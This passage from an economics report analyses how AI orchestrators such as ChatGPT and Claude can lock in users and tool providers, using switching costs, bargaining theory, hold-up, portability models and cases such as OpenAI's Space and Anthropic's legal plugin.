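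In *Platform Annexation*, Athey and Scott Morton (2021) use that term for a large platform taking control of such a tool and running it in a way that interferes with multi-homing. The largest orchestrator could buy the dashboard and delay updates to the other three, or it could stop rival dashboards from connecting properly to its own system. Tool providers would gradually do less business on the smaller orchestrators. Users would then find fewer good tools there, which would give the remaining providers less reason to support those orchestrators.

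Athey and Scott Morton give several reasons why the contract-review firm might not switch to a different dashboard. If the firm already does most of its business with the largest orchestrator, being steered towards it does little harm at first. Replacing the dashboard takes effort, and the new owner can hide the decline or make up for it with better data about its own platform. It may even give the dashboard away. The serious harm comes later, after the smaller orchestrators have weakened and the largest one can raise its fees. The firm would help to prevent this by staying with an independent dashboard, but every other provider would share the benefit, so no single firm has much reason to make the effort.

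Mergers between a company and its supplier can also lower prices, because two separate companies each add a markup. Athey and Scott Morton accept this but argue that annexation is different. An independent dashboard makes money by helping the firm earn more wherever it does business, while one owned by an orchestrator makes more money for its owner by keeping the firm's business on that orchestrator. They think the danger is greatest with a leading platform, since a small one gains from multi-homing and so has good reason to keep the tool open.

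The coding tool Cursor may provide a test of annexation. It became popular as an editor that let programmers choose among models from several AI companies. Barbaste and colleagues reported in July 2026 that its sale for $60 billion was pending. The sale would become annexation if the buyer had its own AI model and rival models began to work worse in Cursor for no technical reason, but a change of owner alone would not be enough. Omnigent would be harder to annex because its open-source licence lets anyone keep running and changing the code if a new owner restricts it.

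### What Apple and Google control

On a phone, an orchestrator is itself an app that depends on another company's platform. Apple and Google run the operating systems and the main app stores, and according to Parekh, discovery, distribution, identity, payments and the interface pass through them. ChatGPT can suggest and open apps inside a conversation, but on an iPhone it does so within limits Apple sets.

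Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, thinks these limits are serious. Parekh recounts a TechCrunch interview in which Chesky said he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that ChatGPT would need a full developer kit and an operating system to become an app store like the iPhone's. Without them, he argued, a version of Airbnb inside ChatGPT would lack much of what the Airbnb app does. Airbnb stayed out when ChatGPT opened to apps in 2025 and has since added AI search to its own app. Chesky's technical criticism also serves his commercial interest in keeping customers in Airbnb's app.

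An assistant seems to benefit from already being on the phone. PYMNTS found that among people who used dedicated AI platforms, 73% of those with Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49% of those with iPhones, and attributed the gap mainly to default placement. Some of the gap may arise because Android owners were already using Google's email and calendar. But companies believe that defaults matter. A British government review cited by Athey and Scott Morton noted that Google reportedly paid Apple $1 billion to be the iPhone's default search engine, even though users can change the default with very little effort.

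Apple and Google don't fully control access to assistants. People also use assistants through web browsers on computers, without going through an app store, and Parekh reports that OpenAI is working on a phone with its own operating system. Until such a phone has many users, OpenAI depends on Apple roughly as the contract-review firm depends on OpenAI. But OpenAI has over a billion users, so Apple would find it much harder to do without OpenAI than OpenAI would to do without the firm.

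### Whether agents can do the moving

Much of what stops people from switching is tedious work that agents can do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that leaving a bank or a payroll provider mostly involves tasks whose success is easy to check, such as whether the data arrived and the payment went through. An agent can match the fields in the old system to those in the new one, test the connections and run both systems side by side until the new one is stable. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect any lock-in that rested on the labour of moving to disappear as agents make that labour cheaper.

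*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) makes a similar case about software in general. Agents can translate between data formats, so two systems can exchange information without weeks of engineering. They can also operate a website as a person would, which makes it harder for a company to trap its users by refusing to offer a connection. On WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on websites, their success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people.

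Codex's importer supports part of this argument, since it moves sessions and settings that a programmer would otherwise have to rebuild. But the importer is a fixed program that OpenAI's engineers wrote to win customers from a rival, so competition between orchestrators can lower switching costs even without an agent that can handle any migration.

An agent can also make unnoticed mistakes during the move. Marro and Torr acknowledge that agents may invent a match between two fields or leave out an important one. If an agent moved a customer's standard terms to a new contract reviewer and lost the limit on liability, later reviews could approve agreements the customer would have rejected. Someone has to check for such mistakes, and Catalini and colleagues expect lock-in to survive where errors would be too serious. In their payroll example, copying the records becomes easy, but the old provider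 keeps the advantage of its tax filings, controls and responsibility for fixing errors.

The company that a user wants to leave can also obstruct the user's agent. Marro and Torr mention terms of service that forbid automated access, and a system from the internet company Cloudflare that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense. Catalini and colleagues think blocking will be difficult, because an agent can scroll, click and pause like its user. They expect platforms to respond by demanding proof that a human is present. Whether platforms may refuse a user's agent is partly a legal question, which a later section covers.

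These arguments mostly concern how agents free people from older software, but they also imply that customers can leave tool providers more easily. The contract-review firm used to keep customers partly because their templates and past reviews were on its website. An orchestrator can now copy those to a competing reviewer in an afternoon, and in doing so it learns more about the customer and gains another set of permissions. Marro and Torr concede that lock-in may move to the agent layer, and Catalini and colleagues say that economic value goes to whoever controls the last interface the person sees. Agents may therefore weaken customers' ties to the firm faster than their ties to the orchestrator.

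Both kinds of cost tie users and firms to the orchestrator itself. The table shows how Catalini and colleagues' distinction applies to the ties described in this section.

| Tie | What an agent can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| User's history and files | Export them, convert them and check that they arrived | Anything the platform will not export |
| User's memory | Write out known preferences for the new assistant | Inferences the old assistant made but does not disclose |
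| User's permissions | List the connected accounts and prepare each request | Approval by the user or an administrator |
| Subscription or commitment | Compare plans and cancel on the right date | Money already paid or promised |
| Running agents | Rebuild each job and run both versions together | A person's decision to trust the new version |
| Firm's integration | Rewrite and test the code | Little, if the new platform is open to the firm |
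| Firm's review status | Prepare the application | The new platform's decision |
| Firm's usage record | Collect evidence of past work | The new platform's willingness to accept it |
| Firm's credentials | Request new ones | Permission from each customer |

Users may not keep the whole saving when agents cut the cost of moving. In the earlier example, moving cost the user $60. If an agent does $40 worth of that work at almost no cost, *s* falls to $20. Her assistant can then charge at most $120 in the second year, down from $160, but it has less reason to discount the first year, so that price rises from $40 to $80. She still pays $200 in all. She gains if the company would have spent the extra $40 from the second year on advertising instead of a discount, or if a better assistant comes along in the second year and she can now afford to move.

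## How dependence divides the gains and discourages investment

Switching costs affect what the contract-review firm earns from an orchestrator even if it never leaves, because they reduce what it would earn without a deal, which is its outside option. Economists often predict the outcome of such a negotiation with the Nash bargaining rule, under which each side gets its outside option plus a share of the surplus. The surplus is what the two can earn together beyond the sum of their outside options.

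Suppose a firm and an orchestrator can earn $10,000 a month together. Without a deal, the firm would earn $2,000 from customers who know it by name, and the orchestrator would earn $5,000 by sending the work to a rival. The surplus from a deal is $3,000. If they split that surplus equally, the firm gets $3,500 in total and the orchestrator gets $6,500.

Suppose the orchestrator builds its own contract reviewer, which raises its outside option to $7,000. The surplus shrinks to $1,000 and the firm's income falls to $2,500, even though its reviews are as good as before. If the orchestrator had not built the reviewer and the firm had built up its website until it could earn $4,000 alone, the firm would get $4,500.

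| Thousands of dollars a month | Firm's outside option | Orchestrator's outside option | Surplus | Firm gets | Orchestrator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Orchestrator has its own reviewer | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Firm has a direct channel instead | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

When the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, each side gains 50 cents for every dollar it adds to its own outside option and loses 50 cents for every dollar the other side adds. The better website is therefore worth $1,000 a month to the firm even if the two sides always reach a deal. If both changes happened, the two sides could earn $11,000 apart but only $10,000 together, so they would have no reason to make a deal.

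Equal shares are only an assumption. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains that the more patient side usually gets more. In his example, Aruna would sell her house for as little as £50,000 and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably agree on £60,000, but if Mohan needs a house urgently and Aruna can wait, the price might reach £69,000. An orchestrator with three other contract reviewers can wait longer than a firm with wages to pay. If impatience cut the firm's share of the surplus to a quarter, it would get $2,750 instead of $3,500.

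The division of the gains also depends on whether a side can use its alternative during the dispute. The firm's website keeps selling while the two sides argue, and the orchestrator can keep sending reviews to a rival. Muthoo calls such income an inside option, and reserves "outside option" for an alternative that ends the negotiations, such as selling a house to somebody else. An outside option may have no effect on the price. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* analyses a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. The principle predicts that the price will be either half the most the keener buyer would pay or the most the other buyer would pay, whichever is larger. If the buyers would pay up to 10 and 2, the price is 5, and it stays at 5 if the second buyer would pay up to 4, because the seller has no reason to take 4. The same model has other equilibria, with prices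 anywhere from 5 to 10. So a website that earns money during a dispute should help the firm more than a contract with another orchestrator that the firm could sign only after leaving.

Most tool providers accept an orchestrator's standard terms without negotiating. These terms are closer to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the orchestrator in the example could offer the firm just over $2,000 and keep nearly $8,000.

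### How terms get worse after a firm has invested

Before the contract-review firm connects to an orchestrator, it can compare the terms of several and choose the best. Once it has adapted its work to one platform, much of that work would be worth less elsewhere.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses a printing press to show what can happen next, which economists call hold-up. The press's owner prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press. Once the owner has installed the press, the only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher could therefore cut its payment to just over $3,500, and the owner would still do better by accepting than by changing customers. Without the other publisher, the payment could fall to $2,500,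 enough to cover the running costs and the $1,000 a day that the press would be worth if the owner moved it.

Hold-up can occur even when no firm starts with a monopoly. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) describes how a contest among many bidders turns into a relationship between a few once one side has invested in assets that would lose value if used elsewhere. A long contract helps only partly, because nobody can foresee everything it should cover.

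In Williamson's main case, the two sides come to depend on each other. The press owner, for instance, could threaten to stop printing just before the newspaper was due. Klein and colleagues use this threat to explain why newspapers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally did not, since a book can wait for another printer. The contract-review firm is more like a book printer, because the orchestrator can call three other reviewers.

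An orchestrator also has a reason not to exploit the firms that depend on it. Klein and colleagues point out that the prospect of losing future business enforces many promises that would be too expensive to enforce in court. If an orchestrator treats one tool provider badly, others may invest less in its platform. This deterrent works better when other providers can see how the orchestrator behaved.

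Williamson reports that by 2006 researchers had tested the general theory, transaction cost economics, more than 800 times, with broadly supportive results. None of those tests could have involved an AI orchestrator, and a platform that deals with thousands of small suppliers on standard terms is quite different from a publisher with one press.

### Worse terms at the same fee

An orchestrator can worsen a firm's terms without changing the fee in the contract. Suppose customers pay $2.50 for a review, of which the orchestrator keeps 20% and the firm receives $2. The firm does 40,000 reviews a month at a cost of 50 cents each, which leaves $60,000 before fixed costs. If the orchestrator sends half of those requests elsewhere, the firm has $30,000 left. To reduce the firm's earnings by the same amount through the fee, the orchestrator would have to raise it from 20% to 50%, which the contract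 would forbid.

Hydari and Muzaffar list several other changes that have this effect. The orchestrator might require a new security certificate for tools that handle confidential documents, which would make the firm ineligible to serve its best customers until it had one. It could change the refund rules, or the attribution rules that determine which sales it credits to the firm. It could also bundle its own competing feature with the subscription.

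Rerouting and a higher fee hurt the firm equally in this example, but the higher fee benefits the orchestrator more. The 50% fee would raise the orchestrator's monthly income from these reviews from $20,000 to $50,000, while sending half of them to a rival that also pays 20% would leave it at $20,000. The orchestrator gains from rerouting only if the rival pays more, the rival's work is better or the orchestrator does the reviews itself. The threat of rerouting can also be useful when the contract comes up for renewal.

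The firm would find any of this hard to prove, because a routine model update could produce the same pattern in its records. A contract that fixed the firm's share of requests would solve that problem, but it would also force the orchestrator to keep sending work to the firm's tool even if the tool became unreliable.

### Control over assets

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, asks who gets to decide what a contract leaves out. He calls the right to decide residual control, and argues that owning an asset means having this right. His example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. Their contract sets the price and quantity of coal but doesn't mention ash. Ten years later, the mine can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. A power company that expects this may instead build its plant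 midway between several mines, even though transport will cost more.

The company could solve the problem by buying the mine and then ordering the manager to dig cleaner coal. But the manager would then need the company's permission to try her own ideas, and the company could demand part of the gain, so she would have less reason to come up with any. Hart developed this theory with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. It predicts that ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more.

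A contract-review firm can invest in things it controls, even though it cannot buy ChatGPT and OpenAI will go on deciding how ChatGPT routes requests. Suppose that, in the bargaining example, the firm could spend $1,500 a month on testing that would raise the joint earnings from $10,000 to $12,000, which is more than enough to cover the cost. If the results are useful only on this orchestrator, the firm's outside option stays at $2,000 and its income rises from $3,500 to $4,500. That $1,000 gain is less than the cost of the testing, so the firm wouldn't do it. If the firm owns the results and they are equally useful elsewhere, its outside option rises to $4,000 and its income to $5,500. The firm would then do the testing, because its $2,000 gain exceeds the cost.

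The orchestrator could also offer to pay part of the cost. Hart notes that this solves the problem when a contract can specify the investment. A contract could set the number of test documents, but specifying how carefully the firm's lawyers should study the mistakes would be much harder.

*Does asset ownership always motivate managers?* (de Meza and Lockwood, 1998) shows that the theory's results hold when people can earn money elsewhere while they negotiate. If taking the alternative ends the negotiations, ownership sometimes fails to encourage investment, and the person making an important investment may be better off not owning the asset. In the testing example, the two sides would then split the $12,000 equally whether the firm's outside option was $2,000 or $4,000, so owning the results would give the firm no extra reason to test.

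Hart cites a few studies that support the link between ownership and investment. A VoxEU column on his work gives one of the theory's predictions, that once a truck has an on-board computer, the trucking firm should own it. The usual explanation is that the computer records how the driver treats the truck, so the driver has a reason to take care of it even without owning it.

### Xie's model of portability

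A firm cannot own the records an orchestrator keeps of the firm's work, but it might have a right to take them elsewhere. Xie models how such a right would affect investment. In the model, a platform first commits to a level of portability, *p*. At *p* = 0, a developer that leaves takes only what it already controls. At *p* = 1, it can also take every record that the rules and users' permissions allow. Another platform then announces how much of an imported record it will recognise. Developers next decide how much to invest, and the first platform sets its fees and routing only afterwards. Finally, each developer stays or leaves.

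The order matters because the platform sets its terms after the developers have spent their money. It makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a developer that has invested *e* keeps only what it could earn elsewhere, *r*(*p*)*e*. Here *r*(*p*) is the return outside the platform on each unit of investment, and it rises with portability. Investing *e* costs *ce*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. A developer therefore maximises

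*r*(*p*)*e* − *ce*²/2.

It keeps investing until the cost of one more unit, *ce*, equals the return it can protect, *r*(*p*). This gives *e*(*p*) = *r*(*p*)/*c*.

Xie illustrates the model with six developers, *r*(*p*) = 0.8 + 2*p* and *c* = 4, so *e* = (0.8 + 2*p*)/4. Xie did not estimate these numbers from any real platform. The profits in the table follow from Xie's equations, with the reliability of the exported evidence set at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

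| Portability (*p*) | Protected return (*r*) | Investment per developer (*e*) | Profit per developer | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 6.83 |
| 0.42 | 1.64 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 8.82 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 5.55 |

The platform does best at *p* = 0.42, where it earns 29% more than if developers could take nothing with them. It keeps a smaller share of the value of each developer's work, but developers invest twice as much. Full portability would raise investment further but leave the platform worse off than no portability would.

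### Two reasons why developers invest too little

Developers invest too little partly because they do not keep all the value their own tools create. Xie calls the total direct value *F*(*e*), so an extra unit of investment adds *F*′(*e*). The developer receives only *r*(*p*), and the difference, *F*′(*e*) − *r*(*p*), measures the hold-up.

An investment also makes other developers' tools more useful. Suppose a purchasing job needs both a contract reviewer and a payment agent, and the payment agent succeeds 90% of the time. If the reviewer improves from 80% to 90%, the share of jobs that succeed rises from 72% to 81%. The payment agent then completes more purchases without any work by its developer. Xie writes this additional value as *G*, which depends on the combined investment of all *N* developers. An extra unit of investment increases it by *G*′(*Ne*).

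The total shortfall in the developer's reward is therefore

[*F*′(*e*) − *r*(*p*)] + *G*′(*Ne*).

In the numerical example without portability, an extra unit of investment creates 1.34 in direct value and 3.64 through other tools, but the developer receives only 0.80. Hold-up accounts for 0.54 of the shortfall and the effect on other tools for the remaining 3.64. At *p* = 0.42, the developer's return of 1.64 exceeds the direct value, which has fallen to 1.17. The developer still invests too little, but only because others receive part of the value.

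Investment of about 0.65 would be best for everyone together. Developers invest less than that until *p* reaches about 0.90, and slightly more than that at full portability. In this example, portability can therefore make up for the missing reward, though indirectly. Paying developers for improving other tools would address the problem more precisely, if the platform could measure the improvement.

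The take-it-or-leave-it offer makes hold-up as severe as it can be. Xie also works out the case where developers can bargain. With equal bargaining power and no portability, investment is about 0.49 instead of 0.20 under Xie's formula, which assumes that each developer can bargain over all the value its work adds to other tools. If each could bargain over only a sixth of that value, investment would be about 0.31. In both cases, a firm that can negotiate needs portability less.

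### When a platform allows records to leave

A little more portability leads developers to invest more, and the platform captures part of the value this creates. But the platform must let every developer keep a larger return, even on investment they would have made anyway. It also pays to export the records, loses business to rivals and bears some of the harm when a record misleads its new user.

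Under Xie's conditions, the platform stays closed if the first step towards portability costs it at least as much as it brings in. It allows full portability if the last step brings in at least as much as it costs. If the first step is profitable but the last would lose money, the platform stops somewhere in between. These conditions assume that each further step is less profitable than the one before.

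The result depends heavily on how much the tools help one another, which Xie represents with a number, β, set at 8 in the example. With everything else unchanged, the equations give no portability when β is below about 0.57 and full portability only when it is above about 27. A contract reviewer that people mostly use by itself has a low β, so a platform has little reason to let it take its record elsewhere. The same profit-seeking platform would allow more portability for an identity or payment agent that many other tools need.

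### Whether another platform accepts the record

A right to export records protects investment only to the extent that another platform recognizes them. Xie models this with a recognition rate, *q*, which makes the protected return 0.8 + 2*pq*. At *p* = 0.42, investment is 0.41 with full recognition, about 0.31 with half recognition, and 0.20 with no recognition, the same as without portability.

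The other platform may have good reasons to refuse the contract-review firm's record. The firm may have changed its model since earning it, or earned it on short English agreements when the new platform's users have long German ones. Xie therefore proposes a credential that gives more detail than a single score. It would state the task, the agent's version, the testing method, who issued the evidence and when, and what the firm has permission to share.

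More reliable evidence makes the other platform more willing to accept a record, but it can make the first platform less willing to export one. In Xie's examples, the first platform allows more portability when better evidence mainly prevents costly mistakes, and less when it mainly makes leaving more attractive.

The two platforms may also each wait for the other to build first, even if both would gain, because an export system is a waste of money unless the other platform accepts the records, and vice versa. An agreement to recognise each other's records would solve this without requiring full portability. The agreement would also have to stay binding on the receiving platform, because a platform that could stop recognising a record after the firm had invested would create a new hold-up problem.

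### Promising a fee instead

A platform could protect investment more directly by promising not to worsen its terms. In Xie's model, such a promise adds *x* to the developer's protected return, which becomes 0.8 + *x* + 2*pq*. To raise the return from 0.80 to 1.64, the platform could make a promise worth 0.84 or allow portability of 0.42 with full recognition. The developer would invest 0.41 in either case, so the platform should choose whichever option, or mixture of the two, costs it least.

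A promise is better than portability when the other platform recognises little. At half recognition, the first platform would need to allow portability of 0.84 to give the same protection. If its losses depend on how much it exports, they would rise from about 0.14 to 0.55. Below a recognition rate of 0.42, even full portability would protect less than the promise. A promise is also better when the records contain confidential documents or go out of date quickly, or when the investment will pay for itself within a short, known period. If the contract-review firm needs 18 months to recover the cost of a new integration, an 18-month guarantee may be enough.

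Portability is better than a permanent promise about fees or routing when the platform needs to keep changing its terms. A right for firms to leave with their records would still let the platform adjust its fees as the cost of running models changes and remove unsafe tools, while a permanent promise would hinder both. A promise would also have to cover routing to be worth much, because a promise about fees alone would leave the firm exposed to the rerouting described earlier.

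Platforms may struggle to make such promises believable. Reuter argues in *Platform Precommitment via Decentralization* that start-ups cannot credibly promise not to change their terms to users' disadvantage, and that this is one reason entrepreneurs build decentralised platforms on blockchains. Xie assumes that the first platform can commit to a level of portability, though not to fees in every future situation. The model also treats the receiving platform's recognition rule as binding, because developers and the first platform can check whether it credits an imported record as announced. The first platform's portability commitment may be harder to check, since it could quietly leave out details that make an exported record useful.

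### Too closed or too open

The platform tends to allow less portability than would be best for society. It loses money when a developer keeps more of its own earnings or a rival takes some of the platform's business, but for society much of that loss is a transfer between companies. If all the business lost to rivals is such a transfer, the best level of portability for society in Xie's example is about 0.84, twice what the platform would choose.

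A platform can also be too open, because it may ignore costs that fall on others. Several platforms might build the same infrastructure, or criminals might steal customers' contracts from a badly protected export. If these costs rise fast enough with portability, the platform will allow more of it than is good for society. In the numerical example, at *p* = 0.42, a small increase in portability would have to cost outsiders about eight times as much as the platform itself would lose from rivals and misleading records combined. With other numbers the multiple could be much smaller, so the example doesn't show whether regulators should require portability.

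### What the model leaves out

In Xie's model, all developers start on a single platform. Many real tool providers already supply several orchestrators, so they can earn more without any exported record. If the protected return without portability were 1.6 instead of 0.8, developers would invest 0.40 with no portability, and the platform's best choice of *p* would fall from 0.42 to about 0.05. Direct customers would have the same effect. The platform would therefore offer less portability to firms with good alternatives, which also need it less.

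The model also leaves out competition for users. If better tools attracted users from another orchestrator, a platform would gain more from developers' investment than it does in the model, and might allow more portability. But exported records could also help rivals attract users, which would make the platform more cautious, so competition could increase or reduce portability overall.

The developer's gain from portability also depends on which orchestrators its customers use. If the contract-review firm's customers use only one, another platform could recognise the firm's whole record and still bring it little work. The 2 in 0.8 + 2*p* would then be a smaller number. If it were 0.5, full portability would raise investment from 0.20 to only about 0.33, instead of 0.70.

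The model's most important omission is probably self-preferencing. The platform in the model has no contract reviewer of its own, so it always wants good developers to stay and invest. A platform with a competing product may prefer them to invest less. It would then be less likely to offer portability voluntarily when firms need it most, which is one argument for requiring it by law.

Xie also tested whether AI models would choose the investment levels that are best under the theory. Five small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, played developers in 12 simulated environments. Either a fee promise or portability raised the best investment level by 1.33 units on average, but the models' investment hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Xie treats this as a test of whether the models could work out the best choice, not as evidence about real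 developers.

A platform could test the theory by randomly giving some new developers a long guarantee of their fees or routing and others a short one. Researchers would then compare how much each group spent on integrations and testing before any terms changed. Xie suggests a similar trial of portability, in which at least one other platform would agree to recognise developers' records. If developers invested no more when they could take their records with them, that would count against the model's central claim.

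## What the owner of the interface can do to a tool provider

A contract-review firm invests less when it expects the company behind an orchestrator to take the return. That company can do so by building its own contract reviewer, sending requests to a different one, studying what users ask for, or changing the programme through which the firm connected. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that the first three don't require a contract with the firm. The company only has to own the interface where users make their requests.

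### Why an open protocol leaves these powers in place

Hydari and Muzaffar accept that an open protocol removes the lock-in that a proprietary connection would create. But the orchestrator still decides where to route requests, how to interpret a tool's results and when to use a feature of its own instead. They draw on Kevin Boudreau's distinction, from his 2010 research on open platforms, between granting access to a platform and giving up control over it.

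The company behind an orchestrator can also add its own extensions to the open standard. When OpenAI launched its Apps SDK in October 2025, its staff said the kit extends MCP so that developers can design an app's interface as well as its logic (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The contract-review firm can use this to show marked-up clauses in a panel inside ChatGPT. However, Hydari and Muzaffar warn that relying on such extensions leaves a firm more exposed when the orchestrator's owner changes them.

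The argument in *Redrawing the AI Map* is theoretical. Hydari and Muzaffar apply their propositions to six kinds of work, including document extraction and auditing, but state that these illustrations are not empirical tests. They explain what an orchestrator could do to a provider, but we need other evidence to find out what OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

### Building a native substitute

In 2011, Thomas Eisenmann, Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne described platform envelopment, in which a platform absorbs another product's function into its own offering, using the customers that the two share. An orchestrator that adds a contract reviewer doesn't have to find customers for it, because people already ask the orchestrator for contract reviews.

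Bundling can make the substitute succeed even if it is worse. Suppose a customer would pay up to $40 a month for the firm's reviews, which cost the firm $15 to provide. The orchestrator then adds its own reviewer, which she values at $28, to her existing subscription at no extra charge. The firm's reviews are now worth only $12 more to her than the bundled reviewer, so she won't pay enough to cover the firm's costs, and the firm loses her. Society can still gain from this if the orchestrator can provide its reviewer for less than $3 a month, because the reviewer then creates more value after costs than the $25 the firm's reviews created.

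To do this, the orchestrator needs a model that can do the specialist's work nearly as well. Hydari and Muzaffar think ordinary prompting is often enough for summaries, data extraction and other general reasoning about documents, but less often where a specialist has proprietary data or long experience of a field. The provider will usually know when an orchestrator does this, because companies announce new products.

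Envelopment is not inevitable, even for tasks that a model can do. Hydari and Muzaffar argue that the most capable models will use specialist software where specialisation is technically possible, despite the prediction that they will absorb it. An orchestrator makes outside suppliers cheaper to use, so there is less reason for it to do everything itself.

The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic give both companies a motive to take over profitable work from tool providers, though they are not evidence that either company plans to. In spring 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated that to justify those prices, the companies would need combined annual revenue ten years later of $733 billion under favourable assumptions and $2.79 trillion under harsher ones. At the time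 of those funding rounds, their combined revenue was running at about $71 billion a year. Peterson also counts coding assistants sold by subscription as part of selling access to models. By that logic, an office app included in a ChatGPT plan may simply be a way to sell and keep subscriptions.

### OpenAI's document apps and Notion

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched Space, a shared workspace inside ChatGPT, and introduced its own apps for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper described them as replacements for tools like Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that only the document app, Pages, was available on the first day. Slides began reaching paying users on October 16, according to *OpenAI Adds Shared Slide Editing to ChatGPT Space for Teams* (EconoTimes, 2026).

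Notion competes directly with Space. Its website, *The AI workspace that works for you*, offers documents, project management and AI agents. But Notion was also OpenAI's partner. A developer's blog post, *Sign in with ChatGPT* (2026), lists it among six companies that began letting people log in with their ChatGPT accounts on July 29, and OpenAI's help page, *Sign in with ChatGPT*, confirms that Notion was one of the first partners. OpenAI launched Space two months after the sign-in partnership began. On the same day, it expanded the partnership by announcing that subscribers could use their ChatGPT allowance in Notion, according to a Chinese-language report, 張 (2026), *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*.

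These facts don't show that OpenAI used the partnership to build Space, which may have been in development well before July. OpenAI says the information it collects when someone signs in includes which outside app they are using, the permissions they approve and details about their device. OpenAI could use this to count how many people log in to Notion with ChatGPT, but not to see what they write there. The launch also doesn't show that Notion lost customers or that ChatGPT steered anyone away from it.

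OpenAI also kept rival products connected. Space can use Google Drive and Slack, and ChatGPT can still create files in Google's formats for customers who have connected their accounts, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work*.

Even so, the native apps have an advantage. When Shipper's agent edited a Google document through a browser, the changes appeared very slowly. Space had no such delay, and he could call on the agent from inside the document. He attributed the slowness to Google Docs not having been built for agents, so OpenAI was not holding back a competitor. But OpenAI can design its agent and its document app to suit each other, while Notion can only adapt its app to an agent that OpenAI controls.

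### Anthropic's legal plugin and the fall in share prices

Anthropic came even closer to the contract-review firm's business on January 30, 2026, when it announced 11 open-source plugins for Cowork, its agent for office work. One of them reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

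On February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters fell by 16%, RELX (the owner of LexisNexis) by 14% and Wolters Kluwer by 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. Other reports put the Thomson Reuters fall between 15% and 18%. Shares in companies outside law also fell. DIGIT reports losses of 10% for the accounting software company Sage, 13% for the London Stock Exchange Group and 7% for the credit-reporting company Experian.

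These falls show that investors expected lower profits, not that any company had lost sales. A plugin for reviewing contracts can't do much direct harm to a credit-reporting business, so investors were probably reacting to what AI companies might do next. They were already worried before that day. A news agency report carried by LexisNexis put Thomson Reuters down 33% since the start of the year, which implies it had lost about a fifth of its value in 2026 before that day's fall.

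Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* placed the threat to Thomson Reuters more in the company's software for automating legal work than in its large legal database. This fits Hydari and Muzaffar's view that an orchestrator can copy general document work more easily than proprietary material. The plugin could take over some of a contract reviewer's work, but attorneys would remain responsible for the result. Anthropic said that licensed attorneys should review the plugin's analysis before anyone relies on it for legal decisions.

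An orchestrator can compete with a provider and still work with it. Hydari and Muzaffar still listed the CoCounsel partnership between Anthropic and Thomson Reuters in May 2026, months after the plugin came out. The contract-review firm might stay connected to Claude and keep receiving some requests, while Claude's own plugin handles others that Claude would once have sent to the firm.

### Changing routing and defaults

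An orchestrator can take business from a firm without building a competing product. It might change which tools its agent tries first, stop supporting a category of tools, or extend a protocol in a way that suits some providers better than others. Hydari and Muzaffar call this gatekeeping. It costs less than developing a substitute because it requires only control over routing. It is also harder to detect than a new product, since a contract-review firm, for example, sees only a fall in calls to its tool.

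Defaults work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's help page, files ChatGPT creates in the cloud may go to Library or Space, depending on which the user has. A user who asks for a project plan without saying where to put it may find it in Space, invite her colleagues to comment there and never open Notion. A new file has to go somewhere, and this default may be the most convenient one for her, so the default alone doesn't prove that OpenAI chose it to weaken competitors.

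Whether an orchestrator gains by favouring its own tool depends on how it charges. In the earlier example, customers pay $2.50 for a review and the orchestrator keeps 50 cents. If it could do the review itself for 40 cents and still charge $2.50, it would keep $2.10 per review, or an extra $64,000 a month on 40,000 reviews. If each subscriber brings in $10 of profit a month, 6,400 of them would have to leave over the poorer reviews before the orchestrator lost money by using its own tool. That is less likely if users find it hard to leave.

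If the orchestrator instead included reviews in the subscription, it would lose its 50-cent commission and spend 40 cents on each one. That would cost it $36,000 a month, so the free reviews would have to attract or keep at least 3,600 subscribers to cover that cost. An orchestrator competing hard for users might still think this worthwhile.

The experiments on tool selection found biases in models, but they can't show that a company intended them. Proving deliberate self-preferencing would require internal documents, or a test that gave an orchestrator two equally good tools and changed only which one its owner had made. A sudden change in routing just after the company launched its own reviewer would be suspicious, but the new reviewer could also be better.

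### Learning from intent data

Intent data is the record of what users asked for, which alternatives the orchestrator considered and which results the users accepted. A firm collects most of this data when a customer reviews a contract on the firm's own website, but it sees much less when the request comes through an orchestrator.

| Stage of a review | What the firm can observe | What the orchestrator can observe |
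|---|---|---|
| Request | The document and the details its tool requires | The user's own words and the earlier conversation |
| Choice of tool | That it received a call | The tools it considered and the one it called |
| Result | The review it sent back | Whether the user accepted it, corrected it or asked again |
| Next step | Any further calls it receives | What the user asked for next |

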